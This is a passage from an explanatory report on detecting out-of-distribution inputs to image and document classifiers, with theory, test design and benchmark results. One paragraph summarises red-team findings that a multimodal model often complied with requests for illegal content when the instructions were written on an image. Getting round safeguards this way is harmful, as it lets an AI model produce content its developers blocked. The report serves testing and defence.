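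The dispute affects what developers should try to improve. If valid and foreign inputs never coincide, a perfect model of p(x) would separate them completely. If they can coincide, even a perfect model makes mistakes, and a worse one may make fewer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which valid inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Using the exact valid curve as the model gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also treats values far below zero as foreign. A model centred far below zero treats larger values as more foreign and reaches 0.92. The best score for ranking inputs depends on the ratio p(x|foreign)/p(x), and modelling the valid data supplies only the denominator.

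### No detector for every kind of foreign input

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any detector that can give different inputs the same score, some foreign distribution Q produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the valid distribution P. The detector then rejects inputs from Q exactly as often as valid ones, so it does no better than guessing.

Such a Q is easy to construct for a detector based on likelihood. Suppose four passport images each make up 10% of the bank's uploads. If one of them now makes up 40% and the other three disappear, the distribution has changed, but each likelihood score occurs as often as before. This change might not matter to the bank, since all four images are valid passports. The proof shows that no detector can catch every departure from P, but it may still be possible to detect toys.

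Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers must say which foreign distributions matter to them, because a detector that becomes more sensitive to some becomes less sensitive to others. If only one foreign distribution matters and both it and P are known, ranking inputs by the ratio of their probabilities under the two distributions gives the highest detection rate at every false rejection rate.

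### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, looked for families of valid and foreign distributions that a single learning algorithm could handle. The algorithm receives a sample S of n labelled examples, all valid. In use, an unknown share π of inputs is foreign, so that inputs come from the mixture D = (1 − π)D_I + πD_O. The classifier h must give each valid input one of K classes and each foreign input the extra label K + 1, and its risk R_D(h) is its average loss on the mixture. Detection is learnable if some algorithm A satisfies, for every pair of distributions in the family,

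E[R_D(A(S)) − inf R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

Here inf R_D(h) is the lowest risk achievable with the permitted set of classifiers, H. With enough valid examples, the algorithm must come close to this risk without having seen a foreign input.

Fang and colleagues show that, when the foreign share is unknown, this requires a "linear condition". For every foreign share α from 0 up to but not including 1,

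inf R^α(h) = (1 − α) inf R^in(h) + α inf R^out(h),

where R^in and R^out are the risks on valid and foreign inputs and R^α is their weighted average. In practice, a single classifier must be able to come close to the best result on both kinds of input at once.

This condition fails when valid and foreign inputs overlap. Suppose half of all valid uploads and half of all foreign ones are the same blurred images, and the system handles all other uploads perfectly. The table gives the error rate for each way of treating the blurred images.

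| Foreign share | Accept blurred images | Reject blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The right-hand side of the condition is zero in every row, because accepting everything makes no errors on valid inputs and rejecting everything makes no errors on foreign ones, but no single classifier achieves both. The training data contain only valid documents and are the same in all three rows, so the algorithm cannot determine which column to choose.

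Removing the overlap is not enough. Let φ merge the K known classes into "accept". The second impossibility theorem says that detection is not learnable over all non-overlapping pairs if

- for every input x, some h in H rejects x;
- VCdim(φ∘H) < ∞; and
- sup |{x : h(x) ∈ {1, …, K}}| = ∞, taken over all h in H.

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that H can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. The last line means there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier in H may accept. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable, but it doesn't guarantee that detecting foreign inputs is, because every finite set of valid examples is compatible with too many different foreign distributions.

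*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proved that detection over all non-overlapping pairs of in-domain and foreign distributions remains impossible even with no restriction on the classifiers. No algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all such pairs, where α is the share of inputs that are foreign. If 10% of inputs are foreign, the bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

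The positive results need stronger assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that a large enough fully connected network can learn detection over all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even at 32 by 32 pixels there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images, so the result gives little assurance for any realistic training set.

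A gap between valid and foreign inputs is more useful. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), defines far-OOD detection as the case in which every foreign input is more than some distance τ from every valid one, and shows that it is learnable under suitable conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri give a simple method: draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept any input that falls inside a ball. No foreign input can fall inside one, and the share of valid inputs left outside shrinks as examples accumulate. If the valid inputs also fit within a region of known size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

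Fang and colleagues leave near-OOD detection as an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri answer part of it by proving that detection is learnable without a fixed gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data if the two distributions do not overlap and neither one's density can change too abruptly.

These theorems fit the toy better than the residence permit, but the bank cannot use them to determine whether it has a gap. The number of balls needed can also grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten balls cover a line, a ten-dimensional cube of the same width needs about ten billion. Pixel distance is also a poor measure, since moving a passport slightly on the scanner changes thousands of pixel values. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the gap may instead appear in the internal features of a suitably trained network.

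### Features learned for another purpose

Li and colleagues doubt that classifiers trained only on the known classes will provide such features. Detectors built on these classifiers usually measure either how unusual an input's features are or how unsure the classifier is about the input's class. Neither measure is the probability that the input comes from another distribution.

A network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart did so with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes the two. A detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

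Even when the features differ, the detector has no information about which differences matter. In networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues selected the combinations of features that best separated valid images from a particular foreign set. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but a selection that suited one foreign set made detection of others worse. The networks' uncertainty was no more reliable for identifying foreign images. It was high for valid pictures containing several objects, while foreign pictures of striped textures scored much like valid images.

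Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both valid and foreign images to estimate how well any feature-based detector could perform. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult set of unknown classes. They call this shortfall irreducible, which may be too strong, since a non-linear classifier might recover some of it.

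They also argue against the usual remedies. Ensembles and similar methods measure uncertainty about the network's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as valid training data accumulate, even though foreign inputs remain just as possible. Training a network to be unsure about foreign examples reduced its accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%. With such training, the bank's classifier could catch more toys but misread more passports from a new scanner.

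Garov and Chaudhuri, writing six months before the critique, were more optimistic. They thought it plausible that existing detectors work because real data have helpful properties that the worst cases in the theorems lack. Pearce and colleagues found negligible feature overlap in networks first trained on ImageNet, which supports this view to some extent. Many of the hardest cases in the critique are near-OOD, such as dogs among cats. A toy differs from a passport in more ways than a dog does from a cat, so a detector may well catch toys. But the striped textures are a reason not to rely on this, and nothing in the sorter's training ensures it, so the bank has to check.

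### What changes when a gate has examples of both answers

According to Li and colleagues, the most natural remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train the classifier on examples of it. An input gate applies the same idea in a separate model, trained on both documents and non-documents to tell them apart. This is an ordinary two-class problem, so a finite VC dimension is enough to guarantee learning. Fang and colleagues consider a similar arrangement, in which one classifier accepts or rejects inputs and a second classifies the accepted ones, but their system must learn from valid inputs alone.

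A gate can also supply r, the chance that an input is foreign, which is missing from Chow's rule. If the gate puts that chance at 97% for the toy, the chance that "passport" is right falls from 93.6% to 2.8%, and the system refuses. But the estimate has to reflect how common foreign uploads are. Suppose the gate learned from equal numbers of documents and other images and gives an upload a 90% chance of being foreign, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one real upload in 1,000 is foreign, the odds fall to about 9 to 1,000, and r is about 0.9%. The bank can correct for this if it knows the real share of foreign uploads, or it can choose the gate's threshold directly from the costs of the two errors.

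The guarantee covers only inputs that resemble the examples, and no collection of non-documents is complete. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. A gate whose negative examples are mostly pets and landscapes could similarly fail on a restaurant menu or a playing card.

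Held-out tests will not reveal this weakness if their negatives come from the same collection as the training negatives. Suppose a gate accepts 2% of the kinds of non-document it has learned from and 60% of new kinds. If 50 of every 1,000 wrong-type uploads are of new kinds, the gate accepts 19 uploads of familiar kinds and 30 of new kinds. Its developers would measure a false acceptance rate of 2%, but the rate in use would be 4.9%.

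## Test reports: how testers find these failures

Held-out data contain no toys, so testers who want to see how a classifier handles a toy have to get inputs from elsewhere. NHS England's *The RISE Tool* describes a trial in which testers did this with a classifier that had a nearly perfect accuracy score.

### The RISE trial

NHS England, the body that runs England's health service, increasingly asks its software testers, or assurers, to check AI models. Many of these testers are used to programs with predictable outputs and find data scientists' measures hard to read. RISE (Risk-Informed Synthetic Embeddings) is a prototype tool that lets them look at pictures and predictions instead.

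For the trial, the team trained a classifier to sort close-ups of animal faces into domestic cats, domestic dogs and wildlife. They chose animals because volunteers could judge the pictures without medical training, and close-ups because they vary little, as chest X-rays do. The classifier was right on 99.8% of 1,467 held-out images. All three errors were images labelled as pets that it classified as wildlife, and one of those was probably a mislabelled clouded leopard.

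An assurer then wrote 14 scenarios that might cause trouble, such as several animals in one picture. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model small enough to run on a laptop, generated 44 more and then another 15. The team cut the combined list to 20, which included pets with injuries and unusual uses of colour. Llama generated five image descriptions for each scenario, and the image generator DALL-E 3 turned them into pictures. The team also added hybrid animals, which they expected to be hard to classify, bringing the total to 288 synthetic images.

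The assurers explored these images on an interactive plot. For each image, the tool takes 32 numbers from the layer just before the classifier's output and compresses them into two coordinates, so images that the classifier represents similarly appear close together. Each point's colour shows the predicted class, and hovering over the point displays the image.

Five assurers tried the plot, two with labels from human volunteers and three without. They found mislabelled wildlife, a mislabelled cat holding a tennis ball, and two very similar lion-like animals with different labels. Some of those working without labels also found that the classifier had labelled pictures containing no animal as dogs. One assurer suggested adding an "other" class to the tool, but NHS England points out that the classifier would need it instead.

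Fourteen volunteers sorted the 148 hardest images into cats, dogs and wildlife. Like the classifier, they had no "other" option, which the team had left out to keep the task simple. If any of the images had no animal in it, the volunteers still had to give it an animal label. A test that offers only the classifier's labels can therefore hide cases where the classifier accepts an input outside its domain.

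A single empty scene labelled "dog" proves that the classifier accepts such inputs and that its 99.8% accuracy did not reveal this. The trial can't show how often it happens, because NHS England does not report how many of the 288 images lacked an animal or how many of those were labelled "dog". All five assurers used the plot, so we also can't tell whether they would have found fewer failures by scrolling through a folder of the same images. Five people can also easily miss a failure. If each had an independent 30% chance of noticing it, all five would miss it 17% of the time.

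The team's guesses about difficulty did not help much. None of the assurers mentioned the hybrid animals, and they mostly reported easily recognisable animals doing something unusual.

### How far simple tests go

Microsoft's AI red team looks for weaknesses in the company's products by acting as both attackers and ordinary users who run into failures by accident. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods calculate how small changes to an input would alter the model's output. This takes a lot of computation and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not provide.

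In one operation, the team tested a model that takes both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers wrote the instructions on top of an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an analysis of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a phishing detector. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos.

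A tester of the bank's sorter can therefore start with a phone camera. Nguyen and colleagues needed thousands of rounds of computation to evolve their fooling images, but anyone can photograph a mug, a doll and a playing card in a few minutes. The red team drew its lesson from experience with generative products rather than a controlled comparison, and the lesson is about finding failures, not measuring how common they are. As the number of products grew, the team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built a tool, PyRIT, to automate part of the job.

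Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise testing the whole system, because testers who ignore other components, such as input filters, will probably miss important weaknesses. The bank's testers should upload pictures through the same page customers use. Even a filter that works perfectly on its own can't block files, such as PDFs, that reach the classifier by another route.

### From failures to operating limits

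After testers find failures, someone has to decide which inputs the system should no longer accept. In *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, Advai, a company that stress-tests AI systems, describes how it does this. It looks for natural failures, which a person could predict, such as errors on foggy, skewed or rotated images. It also looks for adversarial failures, in which a minor, unexpected change to the input causes an error. It then sets operational limits at the points beyond which the system is likely to fail.

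Advai wrote the case study and sells the method. The study names no client or system and gives no test figures, so a reader can't check whether the limits reduced errors. The UK's science and technology department (DSIT) includes it in its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, but states that inclusion is not a government endorsement. Carruthers (2023), writing for Advai, announced that the collection had accepted eight of Advai's case studies.

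Advai acknowledges four limitations:

- Adversarial testing is not exhaustive, especially when conditions change quickly.
- It takes expert knowledge and continual re-evaluation.
- The client needs staff who can relate the failures to the risks it is willing to take.
- Limits that are too strict may hinder the system's ability to adapt to new data.

The first of these undercuts Advai's claim elsewhere in the study that the testing confirms the "precise conditions" under which a system becomes unreliable.

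The approach suits conditions that vary along a scale. If the sorter reads passports well at a tilt of 20 degrees and badly at 40, the bank can test the angles in between and set a limit. Toys don't fall on a scale like this, so the bank has to exclude them by type, with a limit such as "single-page documents only" and a gate to enforce it.

### Do foreign inputs belong in a test?

Testers of ordinary software routinely try invalid inputs. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), a training syllabus from an international body that certifies software testers, teaches them to divide inputs into groups that a program should treat alike. Full coverage requires at least one test from every group, including groups of invalid inputs.

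Research on testing neural networks has mostly tried to keep foreign inputs out of tests. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, and Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, both want to remove these inputs, even though they point out that classifiers usually lack the input checks and error handling of ordinary software.

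Test generators are programs that alter images, or create new ones, until a classifier makes a mistake. If a generator brightens a handwritten 5 until the image is almost completely white, and the classifier then answers "1", testers learn nothing about how well it reads digits. Riccio and Tonella therefore call an input valid only if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, in *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), warn that errors on invalid inputs inflate test results and give testers "little actionable insight".

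Dola and colleagues found that, on average, 42% of the images from the generators they examined were invalid. Developers who investigate each failure by hand would waste much of their time on these images. Invalid images can also make a test set look more thorough than it is. One common measure of thoroughness is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. In one example, 100 valid images activated 69% of the units, and adding 100 invalid ones raised the total to 81%.

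These are good reasons to leave toys out when measuring how accurately the sorter reads documents. But the bank also needs to know what its system does with everything customers send, and the live system must respond to every upload. ISTQB notes that teams use "invalid" both for values that a program should reject and for values whose treatment nobody has specified. The toy belongs to the second group until the bank decides how the system should respond to it. The bank can test valid inputs and other inputs separately, reporting accuracy for the first test and a false acceptance rate for the second. The second test could reuse the images that a test generator's filter discards.

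The filter decides which images belong to the domain, as an input gate does, so its mistakes are relevant to gates too. According to *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), recent studies define invalid inputs as those under-represented in the training data, and use OOD detection to find them. Riccio and Tonella had 220 people judge images from five generators, and compared their judgements with the output of two such filters, both based on autoencoders. The filters agreed with the people 78% of the time.

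The filters rejected valid images and accepted invalid ones. One generator often produced digits on backgrounds that were not completely black. The filters rejected nearly two-thirds of that generator's images even though people judged them to be valid digits, because every digit in the training data had a black background. With ImageNet, the filters accepted every generated image, including some in which people saw no real object. ImageNet's photographs contain so many textures that the autoencoders could rebuild almost anything. Accepting everything still gave an average accuracy of 87%, since most of the images were valid. A filter built this way could reject a passport image from a new scanner and accept a meaningless collage of printed text.

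Maryam and colleagues trained a filter, DeepNaqqal, on human judgements instead. They started with a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its final layers. The table shows how often DeepNaqqal, the better of the two autoencoder filters, and GPT-5.1 each agreed with people. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model since superseded, received only a written definition of validity.

| Filter | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
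|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| SelfOracle (autoencoder) | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |

When Maryam and colleagues tested DeepNaqqal on images from a generator it had not trained on, its average agreement was 96.0%, 81.9% and 92.9%. This supports training a gate on examples of both answers, and the lower figures fit the theoretical warning about new kinds of negatives. However, the images were a narrow set because the generators all started from a 5 or a pizza, so the results are weak evidence of how well a gate would detect toys among passports.

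### A test ladder for the document sorter

The bank can arrange its tests in levels, from images with no content to genuine documents in poor condition. The tester writes down the expected response for each level before starting, then records what the gate, the classifier and the fallback each did.

| Rung | Expected response | What a failure implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blank pages | Reject and ask for a new upload | Nothing checks for content, or the filter favours simple images |
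| 2. Random noise | Reject and ask for a new upload | The gate is missing, disconnected or badly set |
| 3. Photographs of objects | Reject and ask for a new upload | The gate's negative examples were too narrow, or it relies on a shortcut |
| 4. Listed documents photographed on a table | Accept and label correctly | The gate or classifier has learned what scans look like, not what documents look like |
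| 5. Unlisted document types | Pass the gate, then go to a member of staff | The checks after the gate miss near-OOD inputs |
| 6. Damaged documents of listed types | Label correctly or ask for a better picture | A wrong label points to the classifier; frequent rejections point to a threshold that is too strict |

**Blank pages and noise.** Blank pages are worth testing because customers send them by accident, for instance when they scan the back of a one-sided sheet. If the sorter gives every blank page the same label, the developers should check whether that class dominates the training data, since Kang and colleagues found that networks drift towards such a default answer. Noise mainly tests whether the gate is switched on. Passing is little evidence that the sorter will pass the next test, because Hein and colleagues' classifier became as unsure as it should be about noise but stayed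 confident about many photographs from outside its domain.

**Objects.** The most useful objects, such as a doll's face, a playing card or a toy lying on a sheet of white paper, share features with documents. The tester should also photograph the bare table used for the fourth rung. If the system accepts the table with and without a passport on it, it may be recognising the table. The bank should decide beforehand how to classify ambiguous items, such as whether a restaurant menu is an object or an unlisted document.

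**Photographed and damaged documents.** *Computer Vision Intelligence Test Modeling and Generation* (Shu, Miu and colleagues, 2024) lists conditions that suit these two rungs. It describes tests for phone apps that read shop receipts. The test photographs include some that are too dark, too bright, blurred, taken from the side or taken from more than a foot away, and the receipts include wrinkled, faded and stained ones. The tests start from one standard case and change one factor at a time, which reduces 3,500 possible combinations to 24 tests. This also makes failures easier to trace, because when a photograph is both dark and taken from far away, the tester can't tell which factor caused the failure. Customers' photographs do combine faults, so the bank should then test combinations too.

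If the sorter has no class for residence permits and calls one a passport, the developers need to add that class or a better check after the gate. A stricter gate would start to reject real passports before it stopped permits.

A gate that rejected every upload would get a perfect score on the first three rungs, so the bank should never report those results without the results from the fourth and sixth. Rerunning the ladder with the gate switched off is also worthwhile, because it shows what happens if the gate fails. When developers add failed test images to the training data, they need new images for the next test. Otherwise, they will only measure whether the gate has memorized the old ones.

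### How many tests are enough

Testers need to try several inputs from each group, because a learned filter may reject one mug and accept the next. ISTQB teaches that one test per group is enough, on the theory that any other member of the group would reveal the same defect. That is reasonable for a rule such as "reject negative numbers".

Suppose the gate wrongly accepts a share p of object photographs. The chance that N independent tests find no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

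p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

Iyer (2015) gives this formula in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, along with a shortcut called the "Rule of 3", which puts the bound at about 3/N and works well for 30 or more tests.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 300 clean tests, the bank can be 95% confident that the gate accepts no more than about 1% of such photographs. If the true rate were 1%, 300 tests would still produce no failures about 5% of the time. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the tester spreads the 300 tests evenly over the six rungs, each rung gets only 50, and the bound for a rung with no failures is 5.8%.

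The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, warns that ten samples from each of a hundred people are not equivalent to one sample from each of a thousand. Likewise, ten photographs of each of 30 toys are not 300 independent tests. If all the photographs of a toy give the same result, the bank has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5%.

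False rejections need a different calculation because some will almost certainly occur. Under the same guide's "Rule of 30", a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. If the bank expects to reject 2% of valid documents, it should test about 1,500 of them. Iyer cautions against testing until 30 errors turn up, because the size of the test would then depend on chance.

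The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. Testing 300 toys gives no bound for menus, and 300 objects photographed in the tester's office may differ from what customers photograph at home. The 2002 guide rejects artificial images for biometric tests, partly because the results may not carry over to real use. Image generators have improved greatly since then, but synthetic pictures like those in the RISE trial are still better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often customers will cause them. The best source for that rate is a random sample of the wrong-type uploads the bank has received, including any that its current gate let through.

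## Experiments on document classifiers

Published experiments on document classifiers have mostly used document types on the classifier's list but from a new source, or types not on the list. Both tests need documents from outside the classifier's training collection, and no public set of such documents existed until 2022.

### The standard collection

Most research on document classification uses RVL-CDIP, a 2015 collection of 400,000 grayscale page images. It has 16 classes of about 25,000 pages each, including letters, invoices, résumés and file folders. Researchers normally train on 320,000 pages, adjust settings on 40,000 and test on the other 40,000. Early image classifiers labelled about 90% of the test pages correctly, and the best published figure is now 98.8%.

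The pages come from documents that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. All date from 2006 or earlier, and nearly all are scans of paper. The test pages share these traits, so a high score is little evidence that a classifier can recognise an invoice created as a PDF in 2024.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) surveys 34 papers with results on the RVL-CDIP collection. Of these, 23 tested classification only on RVL-CDIP, and six more added only a smaller collection from the same archive. Of the remaining five, two used private documents and three used American tax forms from 1988, on which classifiers score at least 99.99%. Larson and Leach say outside tests are lacking because there is no other public collection of similar size.

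Their audit also found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong and that 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate among the training pages. Identification codes from the litigation appear on 92% of pages, and a classifier that used only features of these codes was 69% accurate. The codes are a shortcut, like the metal token on the hospital X-rays. When Larson and Leach painted over the codes, the accuracy of Donut, a widely used document model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%.

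### Documents from other sources

Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, built the first public test sets from outside the archive. RVL-CDIP has no official class definitions, so the team first studied many pages from each class. They then searched Google, Bing and DocumentCloud, a public repository with many government and legal files, for two kinds of PDF:

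- **New-source documents (RVL-CDIP-N)** belong to a known class but have nothing to do with the tobacco archive. The team found 1,002 of these, covering 12 of the 16 classes, and kept only clear-cut examples.
- **Unlisted documents (RVL-CDIP-O)** belong to none of the classes. The 3,415 examples include court documents, sheet music, timelines and schedules. The version that Larson and Leach used in 2026 has 2,915.

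The team kept the first page of each document, converted it to grayscale and scaled its longer side to 1,000 pixels, as in RVL-CDIP. They tested five classifiers that use only the page image and one, LayoutLMv2, that also uses the words and their positions. The AUROC columns show how well the softmax score separated unlisted documents from valid ones.

| Classifier | Accuracy, RVL-CDIP test pages | Accuracy, new-source documents | AUROC, unlisted vs. test pages | AUROC, unlisted vs. new-source |
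|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.5% | 66.8% | 0.881 | 0.649 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 59.8% | 0.849 | 0.581 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.1% | 60.2% | 0.838 | 0.592 |
| AlexNet | 88.5% | 56.7% | 0.871 | 0.620 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 88.7% | 55.6% | 0.842 | 0.620 |
| DiT | 93.3% | 78.6% | 0.894 | 0.728 |

Accuracy fell by between 15 and 33 percentage points. A confusion table, which has a row for each true class, shows where the errors went. This is LayoutLMv2's row for the 57 new-source invoices:

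| Budget | Invoice | Form | Presentation | Résumé | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.9% | 33.3% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The "budget" class also contains receipts and cheque stubs, which may explain why so many invoices were placed in it. Poor text recognition may have contributed too. Larson and colleagues used a free program to extract the words, and LayoutLMv2 fell well short of its published 95.3% accuracy even on ordinary test pages. DiT, which uses only the image, labelled 86% of the same invoices correctly.

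The softmax score separated documents outside RVL-CDIP's categories from the dataset's own test pages fairly well. When the valid documents also came from a new source, AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.73. At a threshold that accepted 95% of these new-source documents, DiT also accepted 85% of the documents outside the categories, and the other classifiers accepted 92% to 95%.

Larson and Leach attribute the difference to how the pages look. Image classifiers are confident about pages that look like old tobacco-company scans, so their confidence helps separate a modern court filing from those scans but not from modern invoices. Two results support this. Classifiers that used only the text had nearly the same AUROC in both comparisons, and painting over the identification codes on the test pages lowered the image classifiers' AUROC by 0.02 to 0.08. Scanner noise seems to explain little of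 the effect. When Larson and colleagues added artificial noise to the new-source documents, accuracy changed by less than two points for five of the six classifiers and fell by eight points for DiT.

The classifiers often labelled unlisted documents as advertisements, presentations, scientific publications or résumés, but they frequently disagreed about which. On average, two classifiers gave the same label to 58% of new-source documents and only 38% of unlisted ones. Disagreement could therefore help identify unlisted documents, but rejecting every document on which two of these classifiers disagreed would also exclude about 42% of the valid new-source documents.

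### Text, layout and image

In *A Critical Analysis of Document Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Gu, Ming and colleagues (2023) examined which information helps a detector recognize documents outside a classifier's domain. They trained classifiers on 12 of the RVL-CDIP classes and held back letters, forms, scientific reports and presentations, the four that existing classifiers handled worst. Pages from these four classes are outside the classifier's domain but look like its training data. For out-of-domain inputs that look different, the team used scientific posters and shop receipts from two other public collections.

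The experiments compared scores based on the classifier's outputs with scores based on its internal features. The table gives average AUROC for two output-based scores, softmax and energy, and one feature-based score, nearest-neighbour. The energy score retains the overall level of the logits. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an input's features are from those of training examples.

| Classifier and its inputs | Foreign inputs | Softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbour |
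|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (text) | Held-back classes | 0.728 | 0.778 | 0.880 |
| LayoutLM (text, layout) | Held-back classes | 0.695 | 0.909 | 0.940 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout, image) | Held-back classes | 0.682 | 0.874 | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa (text) | Posters and receipts | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.945 |
| LayoutLM (text, layout) | Posters and receipts | 0.698 | 0.908 | 0.955 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout, image) | Posters and receipts | 0.749 | 0.958 | 0.978 |

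The nearest-neighbour score did best in every row. Including layout, the position of each word on the page, also helped, though RoBERTa and LayoutLM differ in more than their inputs. So Gu and colleagues trained RoBERTa with and without word positions on the same pages. Adding the positions raised AUROC from 0.902 to 0.952 on posters and receipts, and also raised it on the held-back classes.

The page image made little difference for held-back classes but mattered for receipts. Classifiers that used only the image reached 0.98 or 0.99 on receipts, compared with 0.92 and 0.86 for two that used only text.

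Most of these models are pre-trained on large general collections and then fine-tuned on labelled RVL-CDIP pages. Before fine-tuning, the features of ViT, an image network, separated receipts from known classes almost perfectly (0.971) but did no better than guessing on held-back classes (0.504). Fine-tuning raised the score for receipts to 0.979 and for held-back classes to 0.894. Pre-training on more unlabelled document pages also generally helped with posters and receipts, but did little for held-back classes. A general-purpose network may therefore detect that an input looks very different without training on the bank's classes, but recognising a residence permit as an unlisted type probably requires that training.

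These AUROCs may overstate how well a detector would work in use, because every valid page in the study came from RVL-CDIP. Larson and colleagues had already found that softmax and energy scores separate out-of-domain documents from valid ones much less well when the valid documents are also new. The "budget" class, one of the 12 that Gu and colleagues trained on, includes receipts, so a detector that rejected every receipt would reject a known type because it looked new. Larson and Leach point out that earlier researchers could not have known this without published class definitions.

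### Results in 2025 and 2026

Correcting the labels in RVL-CDIP greatly improved accuracy on documents from other sources. Larson and Leach trained classifiers on both the original and the corrected labels and tested them on the 2022 sets. They converted every image to grayscale because the released unlisted documents are in colour and would otherwise have been easy to spot. The AUROCs measure how well the softmax score separates unlisted documents from new-source documents.

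| Model | Labels used in training | Accuracy, new-source documents | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT (image) | Original | 71.2% | 0.709 |
| DiT (image) | Corrected | 86.9% | 0.787 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout, image) | Original | 83.7% | 0.832 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout, image) | Corrected | 97.2% | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier (word statistics, image features) | Original | 89.8% | 0.883 |
| Linear classifier (word statistics, image features) | Corrected | 97.3% | 0.947 |
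| SigLIP 2 (image) | None | 93.1% | 0.916 |
| Jev 1.13 (image) | None | 95.4% | 0.912 |

The last two models had no training on RVL-CDIP. SigLIP 2 scores how well an image matches each of 16 captions, and Jev chooses from a list of options. Nearly all of LayoutLMv3's improvement came from handwritten pages. It recognised 16% to 31% of them with the original labels, depending on the training run, and 93% with the corrected labels.

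The best classifiers now label documents from new sources almost as well as familiar ones, but they are less good at rejecting unlisted documents, which fit none of their categories. Nine classifiers trained on the original labels gave unlisted documents average top scores of 82% to 93%, close to the toy classifier's 94%. Training on corrected labels made all nine slightly more confident about unlisted documents. Their AUROC still generally rose, because their confidence in valid documents increased more.

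When the threshold is set to accept 95% of new-source documents, LayoutLMv3 trained on corrected labels and using the energy score still accepts 48% of unlisted documents. SigLIP 2 accepts 80% of them with the energy score and about 25% with the score that suits it best. A developer would need examples of unlisted documents to find out which score works.

In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, Jungo and Fischer (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 Vision, a language model that also accepts images, on only 1,600 RVL-CDIP pages. They trained one version to imitate the correct labels, and it correctly classified 94.2% of documents from new sources. They trained another with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in the required format, and it reached 96.2%.

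A language model takes its list of classes from the prompt, so a developer can change the list without retraining. To test whether the model follows such changes, Jungo and Fischer trained new versions on ten classes, then showed them documents from those ten with a prompt that listed only the other six, so the correct label was never on the list. The version trained by imitation still gave the correct but unlisted label for 77% of the documents and chose one of the six listed classes less than 2% of the time. The version trained by reinforcement gave an unlisted label for only 10%. Jungo and Fischer did not offer "none of these" as an answer, but a model that rarely chooses any of six new options may well fail to choose that one too.

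Language models without fine-tuning can have the opposite problem and return labels that are not on the list. *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026) contrasts them with LayoutLMv3, whose final layer can return only listed classes. The language models got their list only from the prompt, and their wrong labels often repeated prominent text in the document. An unlisted answer can be useful if the system treats it as a rejection. In a test that adds "none of the above" as a seventeenth option, Larson and Leach also count an unlisted answer such as "certificate" as a rejection. They instruct the model not to choose the new option merely because it is unsure between two of the 16 classes.

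### Photographs and blank pages

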